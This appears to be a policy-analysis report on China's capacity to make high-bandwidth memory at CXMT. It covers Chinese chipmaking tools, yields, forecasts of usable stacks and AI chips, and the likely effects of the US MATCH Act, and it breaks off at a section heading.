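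Since US rules leave most foreign bonders available, a Chinese bonder would mainly protect CXMT against suppliers pulling out, as Hanmi reportedly did. Chinese companies lost global market share in every major category of assembly, packaging and test equipment in 2025, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026). Their sales may still have grown despite the lost share, because foreign chipmakers were buying a lot of packaging equipment at the time.

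### Inspection, measurement and testing

CXMT needs good inspection machines to find out why so much of its HBM fails. These machines are hard to build because they have to find tiny defects quickly over a large area. Spotting a 21-nanometre defect on a 300-millimetre wafer is like finding a tennis ball in a circle 1,000 kilometres across.

The American company KLA leads this market. Naura overtook KLA in total sales in 2025, but mainly by selling other kinds of equipment. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with links to Huawei, showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025, including some for measurement and testing. It reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in orders by September, though it is unclear how much of that was for measurement and testing machines.

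CXMT can still buy Japanese inspection equipment, but gaps in inspection could slow its efforts to learn why chips fail. If a stack fails because of a fault that inspection missed on the wafer, engineers may spend months adjusting the wrong step. Tom's Hardware warns that Chinese HBM makers could raise yields even more slowly if they used new local production tools without proper inspection and testing.

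HBM testers check memory dies before stacking and then check the finished stack. To test a stack at full speed, the machine has to send and receive several gigabits a second on each of more than 1,000 pins. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States lead this market. The lack of a proven Chinese HBM tester does not yet limit CXMT, because it can buy from Advantest if Japan allows it.

### Immersion lithography

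#### SMEE's long struggle

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build advanced lithography scanners since 2002. In 2011 it made a prototype that used the same 193-nanometre light as an immersion machine but without the water. It was meant for 90-nanometre chips and sold very poorly, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. An industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said SMEE had spent about ten years promising a 28-nanometre scanner "in half a year".

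SMEE has done better with simpler scanners, which use longer wavelengths and can print only the coarser layers of a DRAM chip. In November 2026 it said that these had processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese logic and memory makers and were available for use over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. At 100 wafers an hour, one machine would take about 12 years to process 10 million, so a handful of scanners could account for the total.

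#### The Aishengna scanner

Reuters reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making immersion scanners. The company had taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate that began testing its own prototype in 2025. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and CXMT was among the chipmakers due to receive one in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*.

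Three days after the first news of the machines, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five of them and that factory tests had begun. That would be Aishengna's entire planned output for the year, so the count may include earlier prototypes.

The scanner can reportedly make 28-nanometre chips with one exposure per layer, and 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning. Aishengna has not disclosed the scanner's speed or its overlay accuracy, which must be high because CXMT uses many masks to make its chips without EUV. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, and Reuters' source said the Chinese scanner was still far from matching ASML's models.

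The Financial Times compared the earlier version of Yuliangsheng's scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a machine from the late 2000s. A scanner of that standard would probably struggle with G5's finest layers. CXMT could use it for less demanding layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones. However, layers printed on two makers' scanners are harder to line up because their lenses distort patterns differently.

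A small HBM line would need only a few scanners. Suppose each wafer needs 30 immersion exposures, and a Chinese scanner handles 100 wafers an hour and works 70% of the time. Three scanners could then process 5,000 wafers a month, about what CXMT was using for HBM at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues expect 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027. That would require 33 scanners, more than Aishengna plans to build for all its customers in 2026 and 2027 combined.

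Aishengna also gets many critical parts from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in supplying them. Chinese chipmakers import nearly all of the light-sensitive coating, or photoresist, that they use with 193-nanometre light. A Chinese scanner would therefore not free CXMT from foreign export controls.

#### How long ASML took

The AI Futures Project judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype scanner was about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, in 2015, and TSMC began mass-producing such chips in 2018. At ASML's pace, China would have a comparable scanner in 2033 and use it to mass-produce 7-nanometre chips in 2036. Another of the project's methods, based on the history of the whole industry, gives 2032 to 2038.

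The bank UBS is more optimistic and expects China to reach volume production of immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because Aishengna could build many scanners good enough for 28-nanometre chips before it builds one good enough for 7-nanometre chips. CXMT's finest layers need precision closer to the 7-nanometre standard.

China could develop scanners faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which designs worked, and they can take apart imported machines and hire people who have worked for ASML. The state is also willing to pay for machines that would lose money in an ordinary market. But ASML developed its scanners with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers such as the German lens maker Zeiss. Aishengna's customers and suppliers have less experience, and its customers will prefer ASML's machines as long as they can get them.

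CXMT can still import scanners like the NXT:1980i with a Dutch licence, so a Chinese immersion scanner would add little to what CXMT can make today. A Chinese scanner would be much more valuable if those imports stopped.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

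The prototype contains parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction. It may be useful for research, but China could not build dozens of copies this way. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the prototype had still not exposed a wafer.

#### Making enough light

In ASML's EUV machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that gives off 13.5-nanometre light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of it. After eleven reflections, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹), so the source has to be powerful.

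| Light source | Date | EUV power |
|---|---|---|
| ASML demonstration machine | 2007 | about 10 W |
| Cymer source in early ASML machines | 2012 | up to 11 W |
| Cymer demonstration | 2013 | about 40 W |
| ASML in volume production | 2018 | 250 W |
| ASML's current production sources | 2026 | about 600 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | reported 2026 | about 100 W |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | over 15 W |

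These figures are not all comparable. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex displayed its EUV source in autumn 2026 without switching it on. Its 1,000-watt laser converts just over 2% of its power into EUV light, or about 20 watts at the plasma. The stated 15 watts was therefore almost certainly not measured where ASML measures, after the first mirror has collected and focused the light. Tom's Hardware also suspects, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, that Langdao measured at the plasma. The company says it needs another three to five years to commercialise the source.

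EUVIC Optics, another Chinese start-up, has built a light source that uses a solid-state laser instead of the usual carbon dioxide laser. In November 2026 its founder said the source could already be used to inspect chips and develop photoresists, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Both uses need much less light than printing chips does.

#### From a light source to a production machine

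A working source leaves most of the machine still to build:

1. **Keep the source running.** It has to produce steady light for months while hydrogen gas and other protection keep tin off the mirrors.
2. **Make the mirrors.** Zeiss takes months to make and align a set for ASML. A research institute in Changchun got EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors were less accurate.
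3. **Print a wafer.** The machine has to move the wafer and the mask, which carries the pattern, in step with each other, and place each pattern to within a few nanometres.
4. **Develop the supplies.** EUV needs its own masks, photoresists and pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the mask.
5. **Run it in a factory.** Engineers then have to make the machine fast and reliable enough for continuous production, and adjust the rest of the chipmaking process to suit it.

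ASML took 13 years to get from EUV machines that could print test wafers to commercial use. It shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, its first full prototype in 2010 and its first model for volume production in 2017, which Samsung and TSMC put into commercial use in 2019. The Shenzhen prototype had not yet printed test wafers by August.

The AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008 and estimates that China could mass-produce 5-nanometre chips with EUV between 2037 and 2039. Using an industry-wide method, it estimates 2038 to 2044. UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004 and is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade.

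Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a one-off Chinese EUV demonstration is possible but volume manufacturing is unlikely within the next decade. He points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon never mastered EUV, though they once dominated lithography. He also suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Western governments that export controls are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). State-funded researchers, too, have to show results to keep their funding.

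#### HBM needs less EUV than processors do

Most EUV forecasts are about mass-producing logic chips, which need EUV on many layers, but Micron uses it on just one layer of its 1γ memory. To expose one layer on 5,000 wafers a month, a machine that worked half the time would need to print about 14 wafers an hour. ASML's early production machines printed about 125 an hour with a 250-watt light source, so 14 an hour would take roughly 28 watts.

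CXMT might therefore find a slow EUV machine useful years before SMIC could make processors profitably with it. The machine would still need accurate mirrors, good overlay and a reliable light source. Huawei, which coordinates the EUV project, also needs better processors, so CXMT might have to wait for a machine.

### When could Chinese tools lift each limit?

The table estimates when a Chinese machine could do each job in regular production at CXMT. The lithography dates build on the forecasts above. The others are rougher estimates based on how much local suppliers already sell and how well their machines have performed in factories.

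| Limit | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Etching through-silicon vias | 2026 | 2028 |
| Bonding with solder | 2027 | 2029 |
| Etching capacitors and contacts for 1β-class memory | 2027 | 2030 |
| Deposition for 1β-class memory | 2027 | 2030 |
| Testing HBM at full speed | 2028 | 2032 |
| Inspecting advanced DRAM | 2029 | 2035 |
| Immersion lithography comparable to the NXT:1980i | 2030 | 2038 |
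| EUV lithography | 2033, for one layer on a small line | 2044 |

The optimistic EUV date assumes that the Shenzhen prototype makes its first chips in 2030 and that a usable machine follows within three years, much faster than ASML managed. Even on this schedule, EUV would be the last limit that Chinese toolmakers overcome. Once it had the machine, CXMT would still have to develop a memory process for it and learn to stack the new dies, so HBM made with Chinese EUV is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

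## How many usable stacks would low yields leave?

At its estimated yields, CXMT has to make about 33 memory dies for every 8-high HBM stack it can sell. If 70% of its dies ended up in working stacks, it would need only 11 or 12. CXMT could therefore sell a new generation of HBM and still make too little of it to supply many AI chips.

The practical ceiling is therefore partly economic. CXMT has a limited number of wafers, and any it uses for HBM can't be used for ordinary memory, which is currently extremely profitable. A harder generation usually starts with a lower yield, so CXMT needs more wafers to make the same number of usable stacks. It might have every tool it needs for that generation and still decide, or persuade the government, that the stacks aren't worth making.

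### How many wafers does CXMT use for HBM?

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to go from about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would raise its share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% to 12%. These forecasts already assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM.

The Korean news site Digital Today gives a higher figure, reporting that CXMT plans to switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, or 20% of its total capacity of 300,000. The SemiAnalysis figures are estimates of what CXMT will actually do. SemiAnalysis expects 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, which is close to the plan, so the two sources may disagree mostly about timing.

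A third figure, which gives CXMT an HBM capacity of 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, is a mistake. It comes from a subheading in Zafar's *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years*, but the article's text gives 300,000 as the company's total capacity. Samsung, by comparison, uses only about 150,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce (2026).

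CXMT has fallen far short of its HBM plans before. In August 2024, Fan reported in *CXMT's initial HBM capacity in Hefei reaches one-third of Korean manufacturers* that the company was setting up a line for 50,000 wafers a month. More than a year later, it was using about a tenth of that capacity. In spring 2026, Mujtaba cited industry insiders who said CXMT had only enough HBM3 supplies for sample runs.

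Even 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 may be too optimistic. CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai will handle about 30,000 "units" a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If a unit is a wafer, the plant's capacity matches the SemiAnalysis forecast, but CXMT doesn't expect to finish building it until the end of the year. If a unit is a single stack, the plant could supply 45,000 eight-stack AI chips a year, which seems very few for a $2.5 billion investment.

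### From wafers to stacks

The number of working stacks follows from the number of wafers and the yields:

stacks a year = wafers a month × 12 × dies per wafer × front-end yield × back-end yield ÷ dies per stack

CXMT hasn't published how many HBM dies it gets from a wafer, but we can estimate a range from the size of the dies. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, after losses at the edge. CXMT's dies may be larger. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) estimate in *The Memory Wall* that an HBM die is about twice the size of an ordinary die with the same capacity. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 die measures 67 square millimetres, so an HBM die of the same capacity would measure about 134, and a wafer would hold about 470. A reasonable middle figure is 550.

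With 30,000 wafers a month, 8-high stacks and the yields in SemiAnalysis's model, the result is:

30,000 × 12 × 550 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ 8 = about 6.1 million stacks a year

CXMT won't make close to 6.1 million stacks in 2026, because that would take a full year at 30,000 wafers a month. The research institute Epoch AI treats the SemiAnalysis figures as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and it allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished AI chip. Together, these adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The same cut would reduce the 6.1 million stacks to about 1.5 million.

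The table makes similar adjustments for later years. It assumes that the number of HBM wafers rises steadily between the SemiAnalysis estimates and that yields don't improve.

| Year | Total wafers a month at year end | HBM wafers a month at year end | Stacks from a full year at that rate | Stacks ready for use during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 6.1 million | 1.8 million |
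| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 11.1 million | 6.5 million |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20.2 million | 12.2 million |

Higher yields would raise the later figures. If half of CXMT's dies and 80% of its stacks worked in 2028, it would have about 20 million stacks that year instead of 12 million.

Earlier forecasts for 2026 vary widely. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks. In February 2026 AI Frontiers estimated that China would make about 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 AI chips.

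AI Frontiers' figure of 7 million must refer to stacks, not dies. It assumed eight stacks per AI chip and a 70% success rate in packaging the chips, so 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 chips (7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7). Seven million dies would make only 875,000 8-high stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips.

Its figure of 7 million stacks is close to what CXMT might make in a full year at 30,000 wafers a month, but it is far too high for 2026. Even 1.5 million now looks doubtful, because most of the HBM3E stacks CXMT makes this winter won't be in AI chips until 2027. China's output for 2026 is probably well below a million stacks.

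### How much would taller stacks cost?

A 12-high stack needs 50% more dies than an 8-high one and is more likely to fail. The table shows what CXMT could make in a year at 30,000 wafers a month. The lower yields for 12-high HBM3E are assumptions, because no one has published separate front-end and back-end figures for it.

| Stack | Front-end × back-end yield | Dies made per working stack | Stacks a year | AI chips at eight stacks each |
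|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-high, SemiAnalysis yields | 35% × 70% | 33 | 6.1 million | 760,000 |
| 8-high, if only a fifth of stacks survive | 35% × 20% | 114 | 1.7 million | 220,000 |
| 12-high, same success rate per layer | 35% × 59% | 58 | 3.4 million | 430,000 |
| 12-high HBM3E, lower yields | 30% × 50% | 80 | 2.5 million | 310,000 |
| 8-high, if 70% of all dies end up in working stacks | 70% overall | 11 | 17.3 million | 2.2 million |

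CXMT would produce nearly 60% fewer usable stacks if it moved from 8-high to 12-high stacks at the lower yields. Total bandwidth would fall by the same proportion, because a stack's height doesn't affect its bandwidth. Total memory capacity would fall by about 40%, because the extra dies in each stack would only partly make up for the smaller number of stacks.

Taller stacks give each processor more memory, but they don't help a country that is short of stacks build more processors. Huawei appears to have planned for this by listing two versions of its Ascend 950DT processor, with 96 and 144 gigabytes of memory but the same bandwidth. Epoch AI concludes that both have four stacks, 8-high in the smaller version and 12-high in the larger. A 144-gigabyte chip with one faulty stack would have 108 gigabytes and lower bandwidth, so the smaller version is probably not just a damaged larger one.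 Huawei can sell the smaller version while CXMT learns to make taller stacks.

### How many AI chips would that supply?

6.1 million stacks would be enough for about 760,000 AI chips at eight stacks each. If 30% of the chips failed in packaging, as AI Frontiers assumes, about 530,000 would be left. Each failure can waste all eight stacks, which worsens the HBM shortage.

The Ascend 950DT needs only four stacks, so the same supply would equip twice as many chips. But each chip is weak by foreign standards. It has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth.

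The 950DT may also need faster memory than CXMT can make. Its four stacks deliver 4 terabytes a second, or 1,000 gigabytes a second each. Standard HBM3, which CXMT's HBM3E resembled in tests, delivers 819 gigabytes a second per stack. Unless Huawei makes up the difference with a custom interface, it will need faster stacks, and CXMT will have to reject more of its output.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM could support about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, out of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds. It expects about half of the total to be 950PRs, the model on Huawei's Atlas 350 card. Huawei calls the card's memory HBM, but Epoch AI suspects it is more like the memory in phones. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous leading chip, and in a picture that appears to show the 950PR, the memory is too far from the processor to be normal HBM. Most of the remaining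 chips depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or obtained through unofficial channels.

Using slower memory lets Huawei sell more chips, but it limits what the chips do well. The 950PR is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computing for each byte read from memory. Generating the answer depends much more on memory bandwidth, so Huawei is saving its HBM for the 950DT.

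China's HBM supply will remain small even if CXMT meets these forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei also has to share CXMT's output with other Chinese chip designers.

### Why does CXMT prefer ordinary memory?

CXMT has been slow to move wafers to HBM because ordinary DRAM is so profitable. Its gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter of 2026, earned almost entirely on ordinary DRAM (TrendForce, *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants*, 2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have shifted resources to HBM, and the resulting shortage has raised the price of the memory CXMT sells (Fan, *CXMT rides AI boom to 80% operating margin*, 2026).

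A wafer of ordinary DRAM usually provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and CXMT's low HBM yields also widen that gap. If 80% of CXMT's DDR5 dies work, a wafer of DDR5 provides nearly six times as much saleable memory as a wafer of HBM.

CXMT's sales give a rough idea of the price at which HBM would bring in as much revenue per wafer as ordinary memory. The company had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times, and its factories can process about 900,000 wafers a quarter. That is nearly $20,000 a wafer. At SemiAnalysis's yields, a wafer gives about 17 HBM stacks, so CXMT would have to sell each stack for almost $1,200 to match that revenue. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $49 a gigabyte, before the cost of stacking. For 12-high HBM3E at the lower yields in the table, the price would be about $80 a gigabyte.

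Those prices are high but might be possible in China. Epoch AI values smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, an estimate it calls very conservative, and Chinese buyers have paid several times the normal price through unofficial channels. One of Reuters' sources expects CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory, according to The Standard.

#### What state pressure could change

The government could afford to make CXMT prioritize HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, a wafer of HBM would bring in about $6,000, $14,000 less than a wafer of ordinary memory. Using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM would then cost CXMT about $5 billion a year in lost sales. Its profit in the third quarter alone was $8.1 billion.

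CXMT's owners have also shown that they can wait for profits. State investment funds held more than 30% of the company before its listing and kept investing as its losses grew to almost 37 billion yuan ($5.5 billion). Another shareholder, Alibaba, has its own reason to want HBM, since its chip division is testing CXMT's HBM3E.

CXMT doesn't have to cut its output of ordinary memory to make more HBM. On SemiAnalysis's forecasts, the wafers left for ordinary memory would grow from 260,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 400,000 at the end of 2028. The new Shanghai factory will have lines for both HBM and ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware. But HBM would take more than half of the capacity CXMT adds in 2028, so choosing between the two will become harder as HBM production grows.

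### When would CXMT move to a harder generation?

HBM4 could be worth making even at a lower yield than HBM3E, because each stack has two-thirds more bandwidth. But its dies may be larger. If CXMT's HBM4 dies were as large as the footprint of SK Hynix's HBM4, a wafer would hold about 445 of them, compared with 550 for HBM3E. Suppose about 25% of CXMT's HBM3E dies end up in working stacks. With the same number of wafers, 8-high HBM4 would match HBM3E's total bandwidth if about 18% of its dies ended up in working stacks. It would need about 30% to match HBM3E's total memory capacity, assuming each die holds the same amount.

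CXMT is unlikely to reach either figure quickly. After about a year of making HBM3 samples, its yield was still around 20%, and HBM4 needs many more vias. Switching to HBM4 early would therefore probably give Chinese AI chips less total bandwidth and memory, although each chip that got HBM4 would be faster.

The shortage of ordinary memory gives CXMT another reason to delay making HBM. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to last through 2027 and probably into 2028, according to The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*. When ordinary memory prices fall, HBM will look more attractive, but CXMT will have less money to spend on learning to make it.

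CXMT will therefore probably concentrate on 8-high HBM3E in 2027 and develop HBM4 alongside it, as it seems to have done with HBM3 and HBM3E. It could send out HBM4 samples without giving up many wafers. Volume production of HBM4 before 2028 would make commercial sense only if yields rose much faster than they have so far, or if the government valued a small number of faster chips more than a larger number of slower ones.

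Huawei's plans point to a similar date. Its Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028, is supposed to have 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Huawei hasn't said how many stacks the chip will use, but if it uses eight, each would have to deliver 1,800 gigabytes a second, about 12% less than standard HBM4.

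## Would the MATCH Act lower the ceiling?

The MATCH Act would probably reduce how much HBM China can make from 2028 onwards, but it would have less effect on the most advanced generation China can make in small numbers. CXMT already has the machines it used to develop G5, and HBM needs only a small share of them. The bill could still delay volume production of HBM4 by years if CXMT could no longer get its best lithography machines repaired or buy Japanese inspection and test equipment. As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law.

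### What the bill would do

Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service many machines in China that American companies can't, and the sponsors of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act want to end that difference. The bill would bar sales of key equipment, above all immersion lithography machines, to Chinese-owned plants anywhere in China. At plants run by CXMT and certain other companies, it would also restrict nearly all other foreign equipment, parts and servicing.

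The US government would first ask its allies to adopt the same restrictions. If they missed a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on their companies directly. These could cover practically all modern chipmaking equipment, because under the bill a single American-linked chip in a machine is enough for the restrictions to apply.

The MATCH Act's proposed terms have changed since the spring. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Act's House sponsor offered in June to add to the annual defence bill. The last column relies on press reports.

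| | Senate bill, April | House text, June | Final version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | About eight months |
| New immersion machines | Countrywide, policy of refusing licences | Countrywide, presumption of refusal | Covers most models still on sale |
| Tools for etching vias | All of them, countrywide | Only those on the strict US list, countrywide | Not reported |
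| Servicing at covered plants | Policy of refusing licences | Licence required | US permission required, no outright ban |
| Covered plants | All advanced Chinese plants, and any plant of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers or their partners | All advanced Chinese plants, and plants of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers | Not reported |
| Expiry | None | After five years | Not reported |

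The eight-month figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and the change on servicing comes from Bloomberg's Eastland. Both match the June text, so the final version may be close to it.

The June text is unclear on how readily the US would allow servicing. Officials would have to certify each year that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that servicing applications would face the same presumption of refusal as applications for new tools, or only that the US and its allies would treat servicing applications alike.

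Every known version of the MATCH Act covers CXMT's DRAM plants. The Senate bill also covers any other CXMT site, including the HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, so it would close the current gap in controls on Dutch and Japanese bonding machines. The House text covers CXMT because its plants already faced US restrictions on 1 January 2026. That condition could be read to exclude plants that open after that date, such as the Shanghai packaging plant, which is not due until the end of 2026.

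The bill's supporters want its controls to cover whole companies because a chipmaker can buy a machine for an older plant and then move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act's sponsors are trying to pass it as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Güngör, 2026, *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*). The Senate's version included the MATCH Act by August, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

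On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final package. Eastland reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last the Act needed for inclusion, and that leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, forecasts the vote for around mid-December.

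The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his focus was on making sure the bill did not pass. Another minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, argues that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export, according to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls.

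These objections have had little visible effect. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that a European official told Politico the White House had described the bill as Congress's idea. Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, refused to make changes that would protect European companies.

China's response is harder to predict. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says observers expect Beijing to retaliate, perhaps by further limiting exports of raw materials. But a Dutch minister who had spoken to Chinese officials saw no sign of this and said Beijing regarded the bill as an American matter, according to *ASML Aktie*. China has already adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law if it stopped servicing machines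 under contract in order to comply with American law.

### What servicing a lithography machine involves

An immersion scanner moves the wafer and mask at high speed while keeping a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The laser's gas and electrodes wear out, ultraviolet light slowly damages the optics, and worn water-handling parts can leave bubbles or particles on the wafer. Engineers try to replace parts before they fail and then recalibrate the machine.

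ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to service equipment. The U.S. Senate bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process, so ASML would need permission even to help a customer by telephone.

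Poor servicing can reduce output long before a machine stops working. If the machine's alignment drifts, the finest layers fail first because they have the least room for error. CXMT could move a drifting machine to coarser layers, but it would need another accurate one to replace it. Losing ASML's engineers might therefore first lower the yield on G5, while older products would be almost unaffected.

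### How long would the machines last?

Supporters of the original servicing ban expected it to work within a few years at most. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected tools would stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that backs the bill, says the machines Huawei relies on could become obsolete within a few years. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, Bernstein said in April that the original bill would make maintenance nearly impossible and could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level.

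The evidence for these forecasts is mainly how much maintenance the machines need. That doesn't show how quickly they would fail if Chinese engineers took over that work, and none of the three sources gives failure rates for scanners that have lost the maker's support.

ChinaTalk doubts that the plants would stop, because most of the field engineers are Chinese, either hired locally by ASML and Tokyo Electron or employed by subcontractors. Chinese chipmakers could hire them if the foreign companies left. But some specialised repairs need engineers from abroad, and local staff may not have the software or measurement data that ASML uses to diagnose faults.

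A shortage of parts would be a bigger problem than a shortage of people. ASML's light sources come mainly from its American subsidiary Cymer and from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether the bill would stop those companies from delivering replacements. For CXMT, it looks fairly clear that the wording would block deliveries, because it covers any foreign item with an American-linked chip going to a covered plant, and a modern laser system almost certainly has one. It is less certain that Washington would enforce the rule.

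Beijing RSLaser makes light sources that might replace the foreign ones, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts for many chipmaking tools. Neither fact shows that a Chinese laser can keep an ASML scanner accurate enough for G5. A replacement has to match the original's wavelength and stability very closely. Lenses would be even harder to replace, but they last much longer than lasers.

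China could also take parts from some machines to keep others running. It has at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Reusing parts works best for those that rarely fail and badly for those that wear out at about the same rate on every machine, because the donor machines' parts are worn too.

CXMT's experience is the closest thing to a test. It brought G5 into mass production after its American engineers left, so a complete stop within a year looks unlikely for etching and deposition. This is much weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML could still service its scanners during that time.

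A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden collapse, with the most accurate scanners affected first. If the final version of the Act requires only a licence, there may be no decline unless the Commerce Department refuses most applications.

### How many scanners does HBM need?

HBM production needs so few scanners that CXMT could maintain it by making less ordinary memory. If each wafer again needs 30 immersion exposures and a scanner works 70% of the time, an ASML machine that processes 200 wafers an hour can support about 3,400 finished wafers a month (200 × 0.7 × 730 ÷ 30).

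| Use | Wafers a month | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| HBM forecast for the end of 2026 | 30,000 | 9 |
| HBM forecast for the end of 2028 | 100,000 | 29 |
| All CXMT's forecast capacity at the end of 2026 | 350,000 | 103 |
| Growth in total capacity from 2026 to 2028 | 150,000 | 44 |

If CXMT had 103 scanners and permanently lost 10% of them each year, it would have about 75 left after three years. Those could still process about 256,000 wafers a month, far more than the number forecast for HBM in 2028. Even if half the scanners failed each year, the 26 left after two years could process nearly 90,000 wafers a month.

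These figures depend on the surviving machines staying accurate enough for HBM, which is the weak point in the argument. CXMT would also have to give up very profitable sales of ordinary memory to protect its HBM output.

### Three ways it could turn out

| Case | Highest generation | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| The bill fails | HBM4 remains the practical limit | Keeps growing, limited mainly by yield and CXMT's choice of products |
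| It passes and allies comply | HBM4 samples remain likely, but volume production could slip by years | Growth slows sharply after 2027, and output may later fall |
| It passes and enforcement is weak | Little change | Grows more slowly if new scanners become scarce |

#### The bill fails

CXMT would keep buying older immersion scanners and Japanese tools under Dutch and Japanese licences. It would still lack EUV, so the limit on its memory dies would not change. The Commerce Department could tighten the rules without a new law, but it has made no major change to the controls on chipmaking equipment since January 2025.

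#### The bill passes and allies comply

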